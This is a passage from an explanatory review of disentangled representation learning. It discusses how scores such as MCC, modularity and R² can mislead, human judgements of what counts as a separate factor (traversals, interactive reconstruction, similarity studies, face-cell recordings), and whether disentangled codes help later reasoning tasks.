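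The calculation starts with the correlation between every coordinate and every factor, ignoring signs. It then pairs each factor with a different coordinate so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and averages over the pairs:

MCC = (1/K) max_π Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, c_π(j))|,

where π ranges over the possible pairings. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) uses this formula. A common variant replaces ordinary (Pearson) correlation with Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so allows each coordinate to be any steadily rising or falling function of its factor.

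Other papers use the same name for different formulas. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) matches each coordinate to its best factor but lets several coordinates share one factor. A code that recorded the column three times and omitted the row and the hue would score 1 under this formula, but ⅓ with one-to-one pairing.

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) instead trains a small neural network on every pair of coordinate and factor and picks the best coordinate for each factor, allowing several factors to share one. A single coordinate that determined every factor would therefore score 1, no matter how thoroughly it mixed them.

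The scores in the table come from applying the standard formulas to the codes for the grid scene, with all states equally likely. D and C are calculated for a readout that recovers every factor exactly and relies equally on any two coordinates it has to combine.

| Code | Modularity (D) | Completeness (C) | MIG | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| column, row, hue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cell number, hue | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
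| column, row, sin θ, cos θ | 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| column + row, column − row, hue | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The cell-number code gets the top result on every score except modularity. Its MCC is high because the cell number is 10 × row + column, which has a correlation of 0.995 with the row. The code has only two coordinates, so the column is left unpaired, and the average here excludes unpaired factors. The code with sine and cosine is perfectly modular but scores lower wherever the formula requires one coordinate per factor. The diagonal code ranks last on every score, tied with the cell-number code on D.

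### A score for linear symmetry

The linear symmetry definition lets a factor occupy a whole subspace, so it needs a different kind of score. Tonnaer and colleagues start with images that known transformations g₁, …, g_N produce from a single base image. They encode each image and then undo its transformation in the code. If the code is equivariant, all the results land on the same point. The score is their average squared distance from their mean M:

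(1/N) Σₙ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹ f(xₙ) − M‖².

Here f(xₙ) is the code of image n, and ρ(gₙ) is the matrix that represents its transformation. The full definition scales the distance and takes the lowest value over all choices of ρ that give each group its own subspace, and the best score is zero.

In the circular code for the grid scene, an object in column 3 has an angle of 108°, so turning the code back by 108° puts it at 0°. Turning the code for every other column back by its own angle also puts it at 0°, so the score is zero. The plain column number can't score zero, because shifts don't act on it linearly.

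In practice, Tonnaer and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the score for groups of rotations in a plane. For each group they find the plane in which the codes vary most, and then the whole-number speed of rotation that leaves the least scatter. They need to know which transformation produced each image, but don't need any coordinate to line up with a factor.

In a comparison of this score with the older ones on images with cyclic factors, methods that did well on linear symmetry also did well on D. They had low mutual information gaps, however, because a cyclic factor needs at least two coordinates. A low gap in such a case isn't evidence that factors are mixed.

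### What counts as recovering the factors

Theorems on identifiability guarantee recovery only up to a certain class of changes, so a score can test a theorem only if it ignores the same changes. Three classes are common:

- *Reordering and scaling.* Each coordinate is a multiple of a different factor.
- *Reordering and a nonlinear change of each coordinate.* Each coordinate is a reversible function of a different factor, such as its cube.
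- *Any linear mix.* The code is a reversible linear function of the factors, so every coordinate may depend on all of them.

The usual test for a linear mix is R², the share of the factors' variance that a linear readout of the whole code explains. The table shows the scores for two independent standard Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂.

| Code | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
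| (2z₂, −z₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (z₁³, z₂³) | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 |
| ((z₁ + z₂)/√2, (z₁ − z₂)/√2) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 |

One code can keep the factors separate but transform each one nonlinearly, while another mixes them thoroughly. Pearson correlation gives these two codes similar scores. Spearman correlation scores the separated code higher, while R² scores the mixed code higher.

How exactly a code must recover the true variables depends on its use. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, call recovery up to a linear map *weak* identifiability and recovery up to order, scale and shift *strong* identifiability. The weak form may be enough for a classifier, because a linear map keeps flat boundaries between classes flat. It's not enough for a causal discovery method that tests whether individual recovered variables are independent of the observations, because those tests are valid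 only for the true variables.

Theorems also differ in what they guarantee. In *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (2024), the hidden variables depend on their own earlier values, and the theory guarantees recovering only a linear mix of them, so the paper relies on R². If the learner is given the rule for how the variables change, it can recover them individually, and the MCC approaches 100%. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) likewise uses the MCC to test recovery of individual variables and R² to test approximate recovery of subspaces.

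Eastwood and colleagues connected the importance matrix to these classes. They proved that if the code has as many coordinates as factors, and D and C are both 1, each factor's readout uses exactly one coordinate, a different one for each factor. If the readouts also predict the factors perfectly, the code recovers the factors up to order and sign when the readouts are linear (with all variables standardised), and up to a nonlinear change of each coordinate when they are nonlinear and reversible.

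The nonlinear result requires that a coordinate's importance be zero only if the readout ignores it. Some importance measures break this rule because they average over cases where a coordinate helps and cases where it hurts, so the average can be zero even when the readout uses the coordinate.

An additional score, explicitness (E), is designed to detect a linear mix. It compares the prediction errors of readouts of increasing capacity, and it is 1 if the simplest readout does as well as any other. If that readout is linear and predicts the factors perfectly, the code is a linear mix of the factors, whatever D and C are.

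### Testing the scores on codes of known quality

Whether a score gives the right answer is hard to check on a trained network, because nobody knows how good the network's code really is. Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing codes directly from the factors. Any wrong score is then the fault of the score, not of the training. They used nine kinds of code:

- a rescaled copy of each factor
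- a reversible nonlinear function of each factor
- a linear mixture of all the factors
- rescaled copies of only some of the factors
- several rescaled copies of each factor
- a nonlinear function of each factor, plus extra coordinates that mix them
- a linear mixture with more coordinates than factors
- each factor spread over several coordinates of its own, such as its sine and cosine
- random noise

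Joshi and colleagues checked whether the scores had four properties. Most tests used five factors, 1,000 samples and five repetitions. The factors were independent in some tests and correlated in others, and sometimes one factor was an exact function of one or two others.

| Desired property | MCC | R² | Modularity (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on correlation between the factors | no | yes | partly |
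| Falls when the code loses a factor, but not when it omits a redundant one | no | partly | partly |
| Does not depend on the number of extra coordinates | no | no | no |
| Is close to zero for noise | no | yes | partly |

#### Correlated factors

The MCC of a mixed code rises when the factors are correlated, although the mixing stays the same. Suppose two factors have correlation ρ, and the code is (z₁ + ½z₂, ½z₁ + z₂). By the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, the MCC is

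(1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ).

A code that mixes two factors can have a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.89 when the factors are independent, 0.98 when their correlation ρ is 0.8, and 0.99 when ρ is 0.95. In experiments, correlation raised the score of a mixed code to as much as 0.97. If two factors almost always rise and fall together, a mixture of them has nearly the same values as either one. The MCC compares only those values, so it can't show what would happen if one factor changed alone.

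The modularity score fell close to zero for even moderately mixed codes. Joshi and colleagues count this as a failure because a linear readout can still recover all the information from these codes. The low score would be wrong for a measure of linear recovery, but it is reasonable for a measure of modularity.

The mutual information gap had the opposite problem from the MCC. For perfect codes with five or more factors, it fell from about 0.8 with no correlation to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99.

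#### Missing and redundant factors

To test how missing factors affect the scores, Joshi and colleagues started with ten factors and removed them from the code one by one. The MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor was left, because it scores only factors that have a matching coordinate. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, and D declined steadily.

An appendix to the same paper argues that D should also be unaffected by the loss, because a factor that no coordinate can predict has no importance and so no weight in the average. This doesn't match the measured decline in D. The difference may come from how the importances are scaled. If each column must sum to 1, a missing factor keeps its weight, and small accidental importances in its readout can make the coordinates look mixed.

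A code can omit a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. When z₂ was always the cube of z₁, both R² and D correctly stayed near 1 for a code that left out z₂. When the redundant factor depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, every score that detected the omission penalized it as if it lost information.

Even a perfect code scored below 1 on D when one factor was a function of another and the code kept both, because a flexible readout can use either coordinate to predict either factor.

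#### More coordinates than factors

When a code has more coordinates than factors, the MCC can fall while D stays high. The MCC was about 0.85 for codes that spread each factor over two coordinates and about 0.65 for codes that spread it over ten, although the coordinates together still determined the factor. D stayed near 1 for these codes because each coordinate encoded only one factor.

For linear mixtures, however, D was too high. It rose from about 0.42 when the code had 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 when it had ten times as many, although every code was equally entangled. With so many coordinates, the readout can probably use different ones for different factors, as with the raw pixels. R² was unreliable for the codes with nonlinear functions of each factor and extra mixed coordinates. All the scores stayed stable only for codes that simply repeated each factor.

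#### Pure noise

The MCC can be high even for a code that has nothing to do with the factors. With few samples, some coordinates will correlate with a factor by chance, and the pairing selects the strongest of these correlations. A code of pure noise had an MCC of about 0.3 with a tenth as many coordinates as samples, 0.83 with half as many, and about 0.95 with equal numbers. R² stayed close to zero because it measures each readout on new samples.

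Joshi and colleagues estimate that noise produces an MCC of at least about √(2 log L / n), where L is the number of coordinates and n the number of samples. For 10 coordinates and 20 samples, the estimate is 0.48, well below the measured 0.83. They attribute the gap to the approximation being loose for small samples, but its size is surprising.

The formula's estimate also depends on more than the ratio L/n. With 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples, the ratio is still one half, but the estimate is only 0.08. The ratio is a useful warning sign, but the size of the error has to be measured for each experiment.

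### Matching the score to the claim

A high score supports a claim only under the definition and the assumptions about data built into the score's formula. An MCC of 0.95 is good evidence that a code has recovered each factor separately if the factors are independent, the code has one coordinate for each, and there are many samples. If the factors are strongly correlated, a code that mixes them could score just as high, and a code with fewer coordinates than factors could do so despite losing most of the factors.

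Joshi and colleagues recommend checking these conditions before interpreting a score:

- If the number of coordinates is more than a tenth of the number of samples, collect more samples or use fewer coordinates before relying on the MCC.
- Calculate every score for a random code too, with the same numbers of coordinates, factors and samples.
- Establish whether the factors are correlated, and whether the code has more or fewer coordinates than there are factors.
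- If there are extra coordinates, report several scores and compare the code with one that has no extra coordinates.

The number of samples needed also depends on the score. In their tests, the MCC usually settled by about 100 samples, while D and R² needed at least 500.

R² has been recommended for correlated factors, but it is 1 for any linear mixture of them, including the diagonal code. It can therefore show that the factors are recoverable, but not that they are separate. Showing separation when factors are correlated requires another test, such as changing one factor while the others stay fixed.

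The experiments cover only continuous factors, whereas shape in dSprites is a category, and they leave out encoders that add noise, as variational autoencoders do during training. The tests with correlated factors considered only linear dependence. A trained network may also combine several faults, for example by mixing two factors slightly, omitting a third and spreading a fourth over several coordinates. Joshi and colleagues tested these faults mostly one at a time, so their results show when a score can mislead, but not how often it does in practice.

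## Human judgement of what counts as a separate factor

Most scores for comparing codes depend on a list of factors, and somebody has to write that list. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, wrote one for *Sinelines*, a dataset of curves that each add a sine wave to a straight line. The height of a curve at time t is

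xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅),

and the five factors are the line's slope and intercept and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. The same wave can also be written as A sin(z₄t) + B cos(z₄t), where A = z₃ cos z₅ and B = z₃ sin z₅. The curves would not change, but A and B would replace amplitude and phase on the list, and a code that scored perfectly against one list would look entangled against the other. The usual reason for listing amplitude and phase is that people find them easier to think about.

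### Naming what a coordinate does

Photographs don't come with a list of factors, so researchers usually inspect the code themselves. They encode an image, change one coordinate in small steps while holding the others fixed, and decode each result. The resulting row of pictures is called a *latent traversal*. If only the smile changes across the row, they label the coordinate "smile".

A traversal tests whether changing one coordinate changes only one factor, but the viewer decides what counts as one factor. For example, when a traversal changes the cell number in the grid scene, one viewer might see a single factor change, position, while another might see two, column and row.

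In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, Soulos and Isik (2024) tried to label the 24 coordinates of a FactorVAE they had trained on photographs of celebrities. They watched traversals of each coordinate on 15 faces and agreed on labels for 14 coordinates, including smile, hairline and skin tone. For two more they used a label that only one of them had chosen, and they classed the remaining eight as entangled. Even an agreed label may not describe everything a coordinate changes. The "smile" coordinate sometimes added sunglasses too, probably because the celebrities who wore sunglasses in the training photographs tended to be smiling.

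Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of naming in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They showed 300 people traversals of 11 coordinates from a β-VAE trained on faces. For each coordinate, participants picked one of 17 options, such as age, nose size or "none of the above", and the researchers went on to use the most popular label. On average, 32.1% of participants chose that label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance, and the figure ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across coordinates. Some of the disagreement was between related options, such as eye size and eye distance, or gender and hair length.

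### Testing whether people can use the coordinates

Ross and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on labels. In their task, *interactive reconstruction*, a participant sees a picture, a target picture and a slider for each coordinate of the code. Moving a slider changes the first picture immediately, and the participant tries to make it match the target. A match required 90% agreement for dSprites and Sinelines and 75% for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Participants could skip a target after 30 seconds, or 45 for digits. The software recorded how many targets they matched, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how large the error was along the way. Participants also rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

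For dSprites and Sinelines, the researchers compared an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders controlled the dataset's own factors. Fifteen people recruited online used all three models on each dataset. For the digits, which have no list of factors, a separate group of 15 used each model. The digit models included InfoGAN, which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and a β-TCVAE trained with labels to store the digit's identity in a separate coordinate. The results below are for models with five continuous coordinates, plus the digit coordinate in the labelled β-TCVAE.

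| Data | Model | Modularity (D) | Targets matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
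| Digits | Variational autoencoder | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| Digits | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 73% | 3.4 |

On the two synthetic datasets, people matched more targets with the models that had higher modularity scores. The gap between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model was significant even after a strict correction for 435 statistical tests, but it was less certain that the variational autoencoder fell between them. On the digits, the labelled β-TCVAE produced significantly less error than the autoencoder, but the difference in targets matched was not significant after correction. The digit results probably overstate how well people did with the harder models, because the researchers excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. In the version with ten coordinates instead of five, they kept only 42%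 of the participants who used the autoencoder, compared with 88% for the labelled β-TCVAE.

Thirteen students also did the tasks while thinking aloud. When they understood the sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction. Otherwise they moved sliders more or less at random and watched whether the agreement figure rose. The variational autoencoder for dSprites confused one student because two of its sliders moved the shape diagonally. Diagonal axes for position would satisfy the symmetry definition, so a person using sliders can need more than the definition requires.

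Luck might explain part of the β-TCVAE's advantage over the autoencoder. The β-TCVAE reconstructs digits less accurately, so it might produce fewer different pictures, which would make people more likely to hit the target by chance. But luck doesn't explain why people did better still with the labelled version, which reconstructs digits more accurately than the unlabelled one. It also doesn't explain the Sinelines results, where the ground-truth model can produce every curve exactly and was the easiest to use.

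Some participants did a different task with static pictures, in which they saw traversals or groups of example images for one coordinate and had to say whether its value in a new image was low, medium or high. This task did not clearly distinguish the models. On Sinelines with example images, people did better with the autoencoder (81% correct) than with the ground-truth model (65%), although the difference was not significant after the correction. The students who thought aloud said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate did. Some questions about the true factors were also nearly impossible, because the highest and lowest angles of rotation look almost the same. A printed traversal is therefore weak evidence that people understand a coordinate.

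The study assumed that the ground-truth models were easy to understand, so it can't show that people would do worse with a different list of factors. People using the dataset's own factors still missed a quarter of the dSprites targets. The best model for the digits also succeeded partly because of human labels, as nearly all the students remarked on how useful it was to choose the digit directly.

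### Words for hundreds of coordinates

Ross and colleagues expected sliders to become overwhelming for codes with tens or hundreds of coordinates. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) attached words to the coordinates of codes that size instead of using sliders. The codes came from *vision-language models*, such as CLIP, which encode images and text in the same space, so a direction in the code can be compared with the code for a word.

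Kubaty and colleagues' method, *CEDAR*, learns a rotation of the code that packs most of the information about each image into a few coordinates. During training it rotates a code, keeps the largest coordinates (about ten), sets the rest to zero, rotates the code back and measures how much the result differs from the original. After training, each new axis is labelled with the word from a fixed vocabulary whose direction is closest to it. They compared CEDAR with a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites the code as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

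| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | For 8 images, say which of two lists of five concepts is better | Participants tended to prefer CEDAR's list to the sparse autoencoder's |
| 22 | For 8 images, select every relevant concept from six, three from each method | Participants more often selected two or three of CEDAR's concepts, and mostly none or one of the sparse autoencoder's |
| 21 | For 10 images, rate how well each of three captions fits | Captions from CEDAR's reduced code did almost as well as captions from the full code, and far better than captions from a code reduced without the rotation |

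These results favour CEDAR, but the studies used few images, and the paper presents the ratings in charts without significance tests. The tasks also tested whether words suit a picture, not whether each coordinate holds one factor. Nobody changed a coordinate to see what else changed with it. The word assigned to a coordinate can also be slightly inaccurate. CEDAR labelled one coordinate "lure", but the images that activated it most strongly showed caught fish and anglers with their equipment, so "fishing" might describe it better.

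### Separable and integral dimensions

All these studies start from a finished code, but psychologists have also studied which dimensions people perceive separately. In the 1970s Wendell Garner distinguished *separable* dimensions, such as an object's size and colour, from *integral* ones, such as the brightness and saturation of a patch of colour. People can easily attend to an object's size and ignore its colour. They find it much harder to judge a patch's brightness without being influenced by its saturation, because they tend to see the colour as a whole.

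Garner's main test was a timed sorting task in which participants sorted pictures by one dimension while the experimenter controlled whether and how the other dimension varied.

| The other dimension | Sorting speed, separable pair | Sorting speed, integral pair |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | baseline | baseline |
| changes in step with the first | about the same | faster |
| changes independently of the first | about the same | slower |

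In a different test, people rate how dissimilar two items look. For example, two items might differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on the other. If the dimensions are separable, the perceived difference is close to the sum, 7. If they are integral, it is closer to the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the differences to about 4.95 and 0.71. The straight-line distance is still 5, but the sum falls to 5.66. Dissimilarity ratings can therefore reveal which axes people use when the dimensions are separable, but not when they are integral, just as a test of independence can't distinguish a Gaussian code from its rotations.

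Under this criterion, size and colour are separate factors, but brightness and saturation form one factor with two coordinates. A test based on interventions would count brightness and saturation as two factors, because a graphics program can set them independently. Correlations in everyday life matter less, because the sorting task presents shapes and colours in every combination. Bananas are mostly yellow, but people can still sort by shape alone.

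Pairs of dimensions range from fully separable to fully integral, so the criterion does not always give a clear answer. An experimenter also has to propose the dimensions, which is difficult for something as varied as everyday objects.

### Dimensions from similarity judgements

Similarity judgements can suggest dimensions without an experimenter naming them first. Riesenhuber's *How the mind sees the world* (2020) describes a study in which Hebart and colleagues showed people photographs of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. The 1,854 objects can form more than a billion triplets, and the researchers collected 1.46 million answers, or 0.14% of the total. Nearly 5,500 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *From fluffy to valuable* (2020).

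The researchers fitted a model that gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, one for each dimension, with most of them close to zero. The model calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their numbers dimension by dimension and adding up the products. The more similar a pair is, the more likely people are to keep it together and reject the third object. Suppose the dimensions are "animal", "fluffy" and "flat", and the objects are a koala (1, 1, 0), a doormat (0, 1, 1) and a pretzel (0, 0, 1). The similarity is 1 for the koala and doormat, 1 for the doormat and pretzel, and 0 for the koala and pretzel. If the chance of keeping a pair together is proportional to the exponential of its similarity, 42% of people should reject the pretzel, 42% the koala and 16% the doormat. The institute uses the same three objects to show that each answer can be reasonable, for reasons like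 the koala being the only living thing or the pretzel being the only one that isn't fluffy.

The researchers started with a model of 90 dimensions and removed the weak ones, leaving 49. People found most of these easy to label and usually agreed on the labels, which included "food-related" and "red". Six to eleven dimensions per object were enough to retain 95–99% of the model's performance. The model predicted new people's judgements of 48 objects nearly as well as the variation between people allowed.

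The judgements alone do not determine these dimensions, because rotating every object's list of numbers in the same way would leave the similarities and predictions unchanged. The model arrives at "fluffy" and "red" because it also constrains the numbers to be non-negative and mostly zero. This constraint is another inductive bias, but people readily understand the resulting dimensions, which is evidence that the bias suits them.

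The number of dimensions also depends on the amount of data. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023), Hebart, Contier and colleagues increased the collection to 4.70 million judgements and obtained 66 dimensions. Some earlier dimensions split, including one that had combined "plant-related" and "green". The new model predicted choices about as accurately as the old one (64.1% versus 64.6%), but was better at distinguishing objects within one category. The institute's statement that the brain breaks the environment down into 49 properties was therefore premature.

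Different stimuli and instructions lead to different lists of dimensions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions for photographs of materials, and *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports 50 for the names of objects. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups compared the same 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where people would expect to find them, and the researchers built a separate model for each kind of judgement.

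These dimensions also differ from factors such as position and hue because they describe how different objects resemble one another rather than what can change about one object. A koala's fur could be removed, but nobody could make the koala less of an animal without changing anything else about it.

### Face cells that match single coordinates

Brain recordings provide evidence about perception that doesn't depend on what people report. The 2022 review by Higgins and colleagues describes neurons in a monkey's *inferotemporal cortex*, an area involved in recognising objects, that respond strongly to one attribute of a shape, such as its curvature, and much less to others, such as its tapering. People can also judge these attributes independently of each other.

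The 2021 study tested whether neurons and a β-VAE divide up faces in the same way. It used recordings of 159 neurons in a face-processing area of two macaques as they viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. The researchers predicted each neuron's activity from the coordinates of a β-VAE trained on mirror images of the same photographs, then scored how much each prediction relied on a single coordinate. This score works like Eastwood and Williams's completeness score, with neurons in place of factors.

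The β-VAE scored higher than every alternative, including ordinary and variational autoencoders, networks trained to recognise faces, and a face model built partly by hand. It scored about as well as random subsets of the neurons used in place of a model's coordinates. Replacing the neurons with random weighted averages of neurons lowered the score sharply, so the β-VAE matched individual cells, not just the population as a whole. The researchers also trained 400 β-VAEs and measured their disentanglement with a score that needs no labelled factors. The more disentangled models matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96.

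They then paired each of 12 coordinates with its best-matching neuron and estimated the coordinates from those 12 neurons alone. From these estimates, the decoder drew faces that the model had not seen in training. The closest alternatives, an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, needed 30 and 27 neurons. When 300 people ranked the pictures by how well they resembled the originals, they ranked the β-VAE's higher than the ordinary autoencoder's and about as high as the variational autoencoder's.

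Only a handful of the neurons matched a single β-VAE coordinate closely, as Soulos and Isik also point out. For about 10% of the neurons, one coordinate explained more than half as much variance as all 50 coordinates of the partly hand-built face model. The β-VAE also captured less information about faces than most of its rivals. In other brain areas, individual neurons may not each encode a single factor. The 2022 review cites recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex and hippocampus in which the variables of a task formed a disentangled-like arrangement that was rotated relative to the individual neurons.

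The face-cell result is good evidence that a β-VAE and part of the primate visual system can represent faces along similar axes. It is weaker evidence that people would name these axes, because the people who labelled the coordinates often disagreed.

### Whether people should decide

One argument for using human judgement is that if a code is meant to help people understand or control a model, a factor nobody can recognise doesn't serve that purpose. *GANravel* (Evirgen and Chen, 2023) applies this idea to image editing. A direction in an image generator's code that adds glasses to a face may also make the person look older, and whether this is a fault depends on what the user wanted. The tool lets users correct the direction by giving more weight to examples of young people with glasses, or by marking parts of the picture that should stay the same. In one of two studies with 16 participants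 each, users found directions for adding glasses, a smile or age that were better separated than those from automatic methods. The measures were whether the face kept its identity and whether a classifier detected changes in other attributes.

This argument applies only where people will use the code, as in an editing tool, for which human judgement is the right criterion. If a program will use the code, the factors don't have to be familiar to people, and a researcher may want to know how a network works even if its factors are hard to understand. For those purposes, human judgement is a temporary substitute for a better criterion.

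Another argument for using human judgement is that theory leaves the choice of factors open. The symmetry definition, for example, takes a split of the transformations as given. People's sense of what belongs together is an obvious guide to choosing, though the choice could also be based on what later tasks need. Human choices can also conflict with the theory, as when people count an aircraft's heading, pitch and roll as three factors but the symmetry definition treats them as one.

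The most direct objection is that people disagree. In the odd-one-out data, Hebart and colleagues estimated that differences between people limit any single model to about 68% accuracy. When the same person saw the same triplet twice, the answers matched 86% of the time, although the repeats came so soon that memory may have raised this figure. The greater consistency within individuals suggests that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people rather than carelessness. Researchers could report how far people agree, or define factors for a particular group of users, but a representation would then count as disentangled only relative to the people whose judgements were used.

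People may also name what they expect to see. The 17 options for labelling face coordinates came from a list of attributes compiled with sketch artists and narrowed down by six pilot participants. If a change wasn't among the options, participants could only answer "none of the above". Tests that don't use words reduce this problem. In interactive reconstruction, a participant who misunderstands a slider will usually have trouble matching the target. But the targets come from the same data as the model. If smiles and sunglasses nearly always occur together, a slider that adds both will match most targets, and the participant may never discover the mistake. Targets with unusual combinations would be a better test.

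The hardest objection to answer is that a network may use factors that nobody has named. Soulos and Isik used brain scans of four people to identify which of two faces a person had seen, and with the eight coordinates they had been unable to label, they were right more often than chance. These coordinates added little information about identity beyond the labelled ones, but it would have been a mistake to discard them as meaningless. People can also understand a factor without having a name for it. One student in the study by Ross and colleagues could tell what some sliders did but had no agreed word for it. Such a factor would pass a criterion based on use but fail one based on labels. Neither criterion works for a factor that people can't perceive at all, a problem that researchers also face when they label the features of language models.

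## Usefulness for later tasks as the test

Factors can also be defined by the tasks that will use a code. On this view, a factor is anything a later task has to read, change or ignore separately, whether or not anyone has a name for it. On a chessboard, for example, a rook's move changes either the column or the row, so it makes sense to store those two numbers in a program that tracks rooks. A bishop's move changes either column + row or column − row, so it makes sense to store the sum and the difference in a program that tracks bishops. Either code would be entangled if used for the other piece, because every move would change both stored numbers.

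Bengio and colleagues recommended keeping as many factors as possible, because one representation might serve several tasks with different relevant features. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a formal assumption of *sparse tasks*, in which each task depends on only a few of the factors and different tasks can depend on different ones.

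### Factors and nuisances

A task also determines which kinds of variation are nuisances. In the grid scene, a program that names the object's colour should ignore its position, but a program that steers a gripper towards the object needs the position and should ignore the hue.

Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, showed the same division in trained networks. Their inputs came from ten categorical variables that a fixed neural network had scrambled, and they trained each model on 50 classification tasks that depended on only five of the variables. The layer before the output consisted of groups of neurons with exactly one active neuron per group, so each group could act as a label. In all five runs, the model solved the tasks and this layer recovered the five relevant variables. The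 other five variables had the same structure but acted only as noise, though they would have been the factors if the tasks had depended on them instead.

### Four quantities with two degrees of freedom

Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit to show that even a complete list of measurable quantities leaves the choice of factors open. Current flows through a resistor, and instruments measure the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two physical laws connect them:

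R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α is a constant of the material. The list has four entries, but only two of them can vary freely.

Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20 °C and α is 0.004 per degree. A current of 0.05 amperes then gives 5 volts. Heating the resistor to 70 °C raises its resistance to 120 ohms. The voltage rises to 6 volts if the power supply holds the current steady, or the current falls to about 0.042 amperes if it holds the voltage steady. "Changing only the temperature" therefore means keeping the current fixed in the code (T, I) and keeping the voltage fixed in the code (T, V). As long as some current flows, every pair except (T, R) determines the other two quantities.

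Joshi and colleagues consider a code that keeps only (T, I) to be as valid as one that keeps all four quantities. They conclude that the right level of description depends on the later task, and that nobody can find it by examining the representation alone. For example, checking for overheating requires the temperature, while choosing a fuse requires the current.

### Three claims that need different evidence

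Discussions of usefulness often run together three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Separated codes help with later tasks. | Codes with higher separation scores do better on those tasks. |
| They help because they are separated. | The advantage remains when the codes hold the same information. |
| Usefulness is what separation means. | The definition sorts codes sensibly; no correlation can establish it. |

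Experiments need to control for how much information a representation keeps, because an encoder that discards an object's size will do badly on tasks that involve size and may also get a low disentanglement score. Defining "disentangled" as "useful for later tasks" conflicts with the usual experiments, because their finding that disentangled representations are useful would then be true by definition.

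### Abstract visual reasoning

Locatello and colleagues had found that disentangled representations did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed when the later task was to predict the factors themselves. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) tried a harder task, modelled on the Raven's Progressive Matrices intelligence test. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and chooses it from six candidates. One to three factors, such as wall colour, stay constant along each row, and the solver has to work out which.

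Van Steenkiste and colleagues (2019) trained 360 encoders on versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, using the same family of variational autoencoders as Locatello and colleagues. They then froze each encoder and trained ten reasoning networks on its codes, 3,600 in all. Up to about 20,000 training steps, more disentangled codes led to higher accuracy, and two of the separation scores predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. By 100,000 steps, the correlation between separation and accuracy had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error was the better predictor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on Shapes3D and also found a benefit only when examples were scarce.

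"Scarce" is relative here, since 20,000 steps with 32 new puzzles each add up to 640,000 puzzles. The experiments support the claim that separated codes help early in training. They are less convincing about why, because reconstruction error is only a rough measure of how much information a code keeps. It averages over pixels, so a code can reconstruct a picture well and still miss a small detail that a puzzle depends on.

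#### Codes that are equally easy to read

Nai, Wen and colleagues made the strongest case against separation as the cause in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024). They trained 360 autoencoders of the same kinds and 360 encoders with *BYOL*, a method that teaches a network to give similar codes to altered versions of the same picture and does not encourage separate coordinates. For each encoder they trained five reasoning networks of the earlier type and five transformers, for 7,200 in all. The table compares the best encoders of each kind and gives their separation scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

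| Images and reasoning network | Best autoencoder: accuracy | Its separation | Best BYOL encoder: accuracy | Its separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, earlier type | 84.8% | 0.60 | 87.1% | 0.13 |
| Shapes3D, transformer | 87.0% | 0.68 | 88.0% | 0.12 |
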